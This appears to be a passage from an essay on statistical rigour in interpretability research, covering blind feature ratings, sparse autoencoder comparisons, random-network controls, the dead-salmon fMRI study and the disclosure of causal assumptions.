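A single random draw can also mislead. Van der Ben and colleagues labeled one feature of Apertus-8B five times, each time from a different random draw of examples. One draw led to the label "Specific names or titles followed by a brief description", with a simulation score of 0.529. Another led to "Specific names, places, or technical terms", with a score of −0.472. The five simulation scores averaged about 0.05. The label with the best simulation score also had the worst detection score, so a researcher who reported only one draw and one measure could have made this feature look well understood or not understood at all.

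### Blind ratings across the whole range

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic compared sparse autoencoder features with neurons in a one-layer language model. They thought their earlier work had relied too much on top-activating examples, where many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning. So this time they divided each feature's range, from zero to its highest activation, into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. One of the researchers then scored randomly chosen features and neurons without knowing which were which.

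The scores went up to 14 and covered how confident the rater was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it matched both the text that activated the feature and the words the feature made more likely. The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so for a typical neuron the rater could not form a hypothesis. Weaker activations fit the interpretations less well than strong ones.

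A gap that large is unlikely to be an accident of sampling, but the study's only rater was one of its authors. The rater may sometimes have guessed correctly that a muddled set of examples came from a neuron. The 412 scores are not independent, since several came from the same feature. The researchers reasonably left out the 460 of 4,096 features that never fired or fired extremely rarely, so the results describe only the remaining features.

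The researchers called the method labor-intensive, which is why the sample was small. They also published an interface that lets readers list the features in random order, which took much less work.

### Comparing methods without knowing which is which

Blinding matters most when researchers rate their own method against an older one. It stops raters from systematically giving the new method the benefit of the doubt, though it can't make an ambiguous example clear.

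Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, used blind ratings to test a new design, the Gated SAE. Five people rated 150 randomly sampled features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B. Half the features came from the new design and half from the standard one. The raters saw them in random order and answered yes (2 points), maybe (1) or no (0) to whether each was interpretable. They didn't know which design had produced each feature, but because of a technical problem they did know which Gemma features came from attention layers.

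Gated features scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90 percent interval from 0 to 0.26 (p = 0.060). The researchers concluded that the features were "at least comparable" but that they could not definitively call them more interpretable. A few selected gated features might well have left a stronger impression. Although the study was blind, it asked raters whether an explanation existed "in particular" for a feature's highest-activating examples, so the ratings still gave more weight to the top of the activation range.

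*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same group, corrected this. It had five raters judge one feature from each of 81 SAEs, for 405 ratings in total, using examples from the full range of activation. The three SAE designs received similar ratings. With 135 ratings per design, a share near one half has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

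The automated part of *Jumping Ahead* was less careful. A language model labeled 1,000 features from each SAE and then predicted their activations on the same text it had used to write the labels, when it should have used new text. The researchers did include an SAE with random weights as a control. Its scores were much lower than the trained SAEs' scores but still averaged clearly above zero. Without the control, readers might have assumed that a useless SAE would score zero.

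### Examples that the prototypes leave out

In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue that typical examples, or prototypes, hide the variety in a dataset, and that people also need "criticism", meaning examples that the prototypes fail to represent.

Their method, MMD-critic, finds these examples by calculation. It uses a similarity measure k to compare a point x with the n items in the dataset and with the m prototypes:

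witness(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ k(x, zⱼ)

Here the subscripted x's are the data and the z's are the prototypes. A large positive value means that many items in the dataset are like x but few prototypes are.

The same idea would work for the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 percent of its activating images show cats and 30 percent show cars, and that similarity is 1 for two images of the same kind and 0 for a cat and a car. If every prototype is a cat, the witness value is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 for a cat and 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 for a car, so a car would appear next to the row of cats.

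In a pilot study, which is only preliminary evidence, people did best when they saw both prototypes and criticism. Using a fixed rule also prevents researchers from picking mild counterexamples by hand. However, the exhibit is less tidy, and the result depends on the similarity measure. For example, if the measure treats cats and cars as alike, the rule would not select the cars as counterexamples.

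### The dead salmon

Random controls have a famous precedent in brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then looked for voxels that were more active while the salmon was shown a photograph than during rest.

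They found 16 such voxels out of 8,064, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity. Each had passed a threshold of p < 0.001, which sounds strict. But if every voxel has one chance in a thousand of passing by accident, about eight of them should pass, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴ ≈ 99.97 percent

This calculation treats the voxels as independent, but signals in neighboring voxels tend to rise and fall together. False positives therefore appear in clumps that look like real activity.

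The remedy is to correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by that number, so 0.05 becomes about 0.000006. Bennett and colleagues used two less strict methods, one that limits the chance of any false positive and another that limits the expected share of false positives among the results. No voxels passed under either method, even when the researchers relaxed the limits to 25 percent.

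Bennett and colleagues later published the experiment in a journal, with a count of how often other researchers made this correction. In five journals in 2008, 347 of 490 fMRI studies (71 percent) used it. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers did. All the major software packages included the correction, and Bennett and colleagues suspected that researchers avoided it because it also makes real effects harder to detect. According to Improbable Research's *Statistics lessons from a dead salmon* (2025), the share of fMRI articles without correction fell from 25–40 percent in 2009 to 10 percent in 2012, the year the salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, though this could be a coincidence.

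The salmon is itself a single striking example, but one is enough to show that a common analysis can find brain activity where there is none. The evidence for how common the practice was comes from the journal counts. Neither the salmon nor the counts show how many published findings were false.

Likewise, a researcher who tests 10,000 features for a link with deception at p < 0.001 should expect about ten to pass even if none is related to deception. Correcting for this requires knowing how many features the researcher tested. Bennett and colleagues point out that the correction does not fix circular analysis.

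### A BERT with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper from December 2025, applies the lesson to neural networks. The researchers gave a BERT model random weights and ran 300 sentences from IMDB movie reviews through it. They averaged each layer's activations over the sentence and looked at the directions in which these averages varied most. Several of these directions correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05, uncorrected). A probe (a simple classifier) trained on the activations also did better than guessing.

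The paper acknowledges that correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The probe is a harder case because, like Adebayo and colleagues' saliency maps and the SAEs trained on random networks, it may be picking up something already in the input, such as the word "wonderful".

The proposed solution is to compare a trained network with many random ones instead of with guessing. If B is the number of random networks, the p-value is

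p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

The researchers tried this with 100 random networks on three tasks:

| What the probe predicted | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | BERT | Every layer better | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech of a word | BERT | Every layer better | Only the middle layers significantly better |
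| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160M | Better | Final layers significantly better |

In the test with places, the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the later processing. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in location, and the output of the last random layer still accounted for 38 percent. The trained model's final layers did better, so the finding holds under this control, but the effect is smaller than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

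Much of the information about grammar is already in the input, and the control measures only what BERT's trained layers add. The other results therefore do not show that the early layers lack this information.

### Four ways to be wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure:

- Estimation error. The result changes with the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or the researcher has not corrected for multiple tests. The unstable label scores for Apertus-8B are an example.
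- Misspecification. Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when someone explains single neurons in a network that spreads its features over many.
- Non-identifiability. Several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as with the tiny network that computes XOR.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim. A researcher shows that a probe can read a concept from a layer and reports that the network computes or uses it.

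The random BERT case involves both estimation error and a mismatch. Ordinary statistics can handle the estimation error, and random controls can handle much of the mismatch. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest problem, because choosing between explanations that predict the same results requires different experiments rather than more precise measurements.

It recommends that researchers state which behavior they are explaining, on which inputs, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measure error. They should report how much error remains in the best explanation and, if several explanations fit equally well, report all of them. They should also give the uncertainty, compare the result with suitable controls, and say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive or causal. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that a single unstable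 estimate of a circuit can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

According to the position paper, these steps need not take much extra computation. Researchers can reuse stored activations to estimate uncertainty, and some controls take no more than one extra run of the model. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048. This takes little computation for a probe but much more for a sparse autoencoder, because researchers must train a new one for each random network. The paper exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses, so researchers can still publish a curious feature without these steps if they present it as a hypothesis.

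### Unstated causal assumptions

A causal claim also depends on assumptions that the experiment does not test. Activation patching, for instance, identifies the pathway a model normally uses only if the patch does not wake a dormant one. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked whether researchers state such assumptions. In May 2026 they published an audit of ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and related methods:

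| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper have a section on its causal assumptions, or discuss them elsewhere (partly)? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Does it test whether they could be false? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does it treat a score, such as faithfulness, as causal support without stating the assumptions? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The two papers that clearly separated scores from assumptions were both critiques of existing methods.

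The audit lacks some safeguards that this kind of evidence needs. Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand, and one person coded them. They say the counts are not estimates for the whole field, and they released their reasons for each decision so that others can challenge them. Some decisions are debatable. For example, Lin and Liu record no test of assumptions for Wang and colleagues' name-completion circuit, although Wang and colleagues did search for evidence that the circuit was incomplete, and found some.

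Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers independently. They again found no dedicated section on assumptions, but this adds almost nothing to the first result because they read only the abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, where such a section could hardly appear. Between 19 and 26 of the papers used a score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how the researchers resolved the coders' disagreements. The coders agreed only weakly on how well papers disclosed assumptions (κ = 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

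The case for disclosure does not depend on these counts. Lin and Liu want researchers to state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and what strategy supports it. In the main text, researchers would number their assumptions and, for each one, give a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a statement of what would count against it. They would also discuss how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed. These disclosures would have made it easier to raise the problem of dormant pathways before Makelov and colleagues demonstrated it. Lin and Liu concede that such sections could become boilerplate, and ask reviewers to look for real tests.

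*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes guidelines for the whole field, with results in a format that software can read and recalculate. Researchers who can't carry out a check would estimate how much uncertainty this leaves, and approaches that don't follow the guidelines would be marked "largely uncertain". This is more practical than requiring every check, because some methods don't work on some models.

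### Fair procedures with poor standards

None of these rules defines what should count as a clear feature. Suppose blind raters see the 20 top-activating examples for each of 50 random features and call 45 of the features clear. The estimated share of clear features is 90 percent, with an interval of about 79 to 96 percent. The invented "baseball neuron" would have passed this test, although only 6 percent of its firings were about baseball. Even with fair sampling and a correct interval, the estimate measures how clear the top examples look, not how well anyone understands the features. Adding raters who use the same standard would not fix this.

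Even a better standard for clarity may not measure usefulness. *Jumping Ahead* cautions that this applies to its own ratings, because nobody knew how well those ratings predicted whether an SAE would help people analyze or control a model.

Random controls have a similar limit, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing them "a low bar". A result that beats a random network depends on something the network learned, but the researcher may have described it wrongly. In Huang and colleagues' tests, for example, GPT-4's labels easily beat randomly assigned ones but still contained surprising errors. A more demanding control tests a plausible rival explanation, such as that the feature labeled "references to coffee" responds to the letters "coff".
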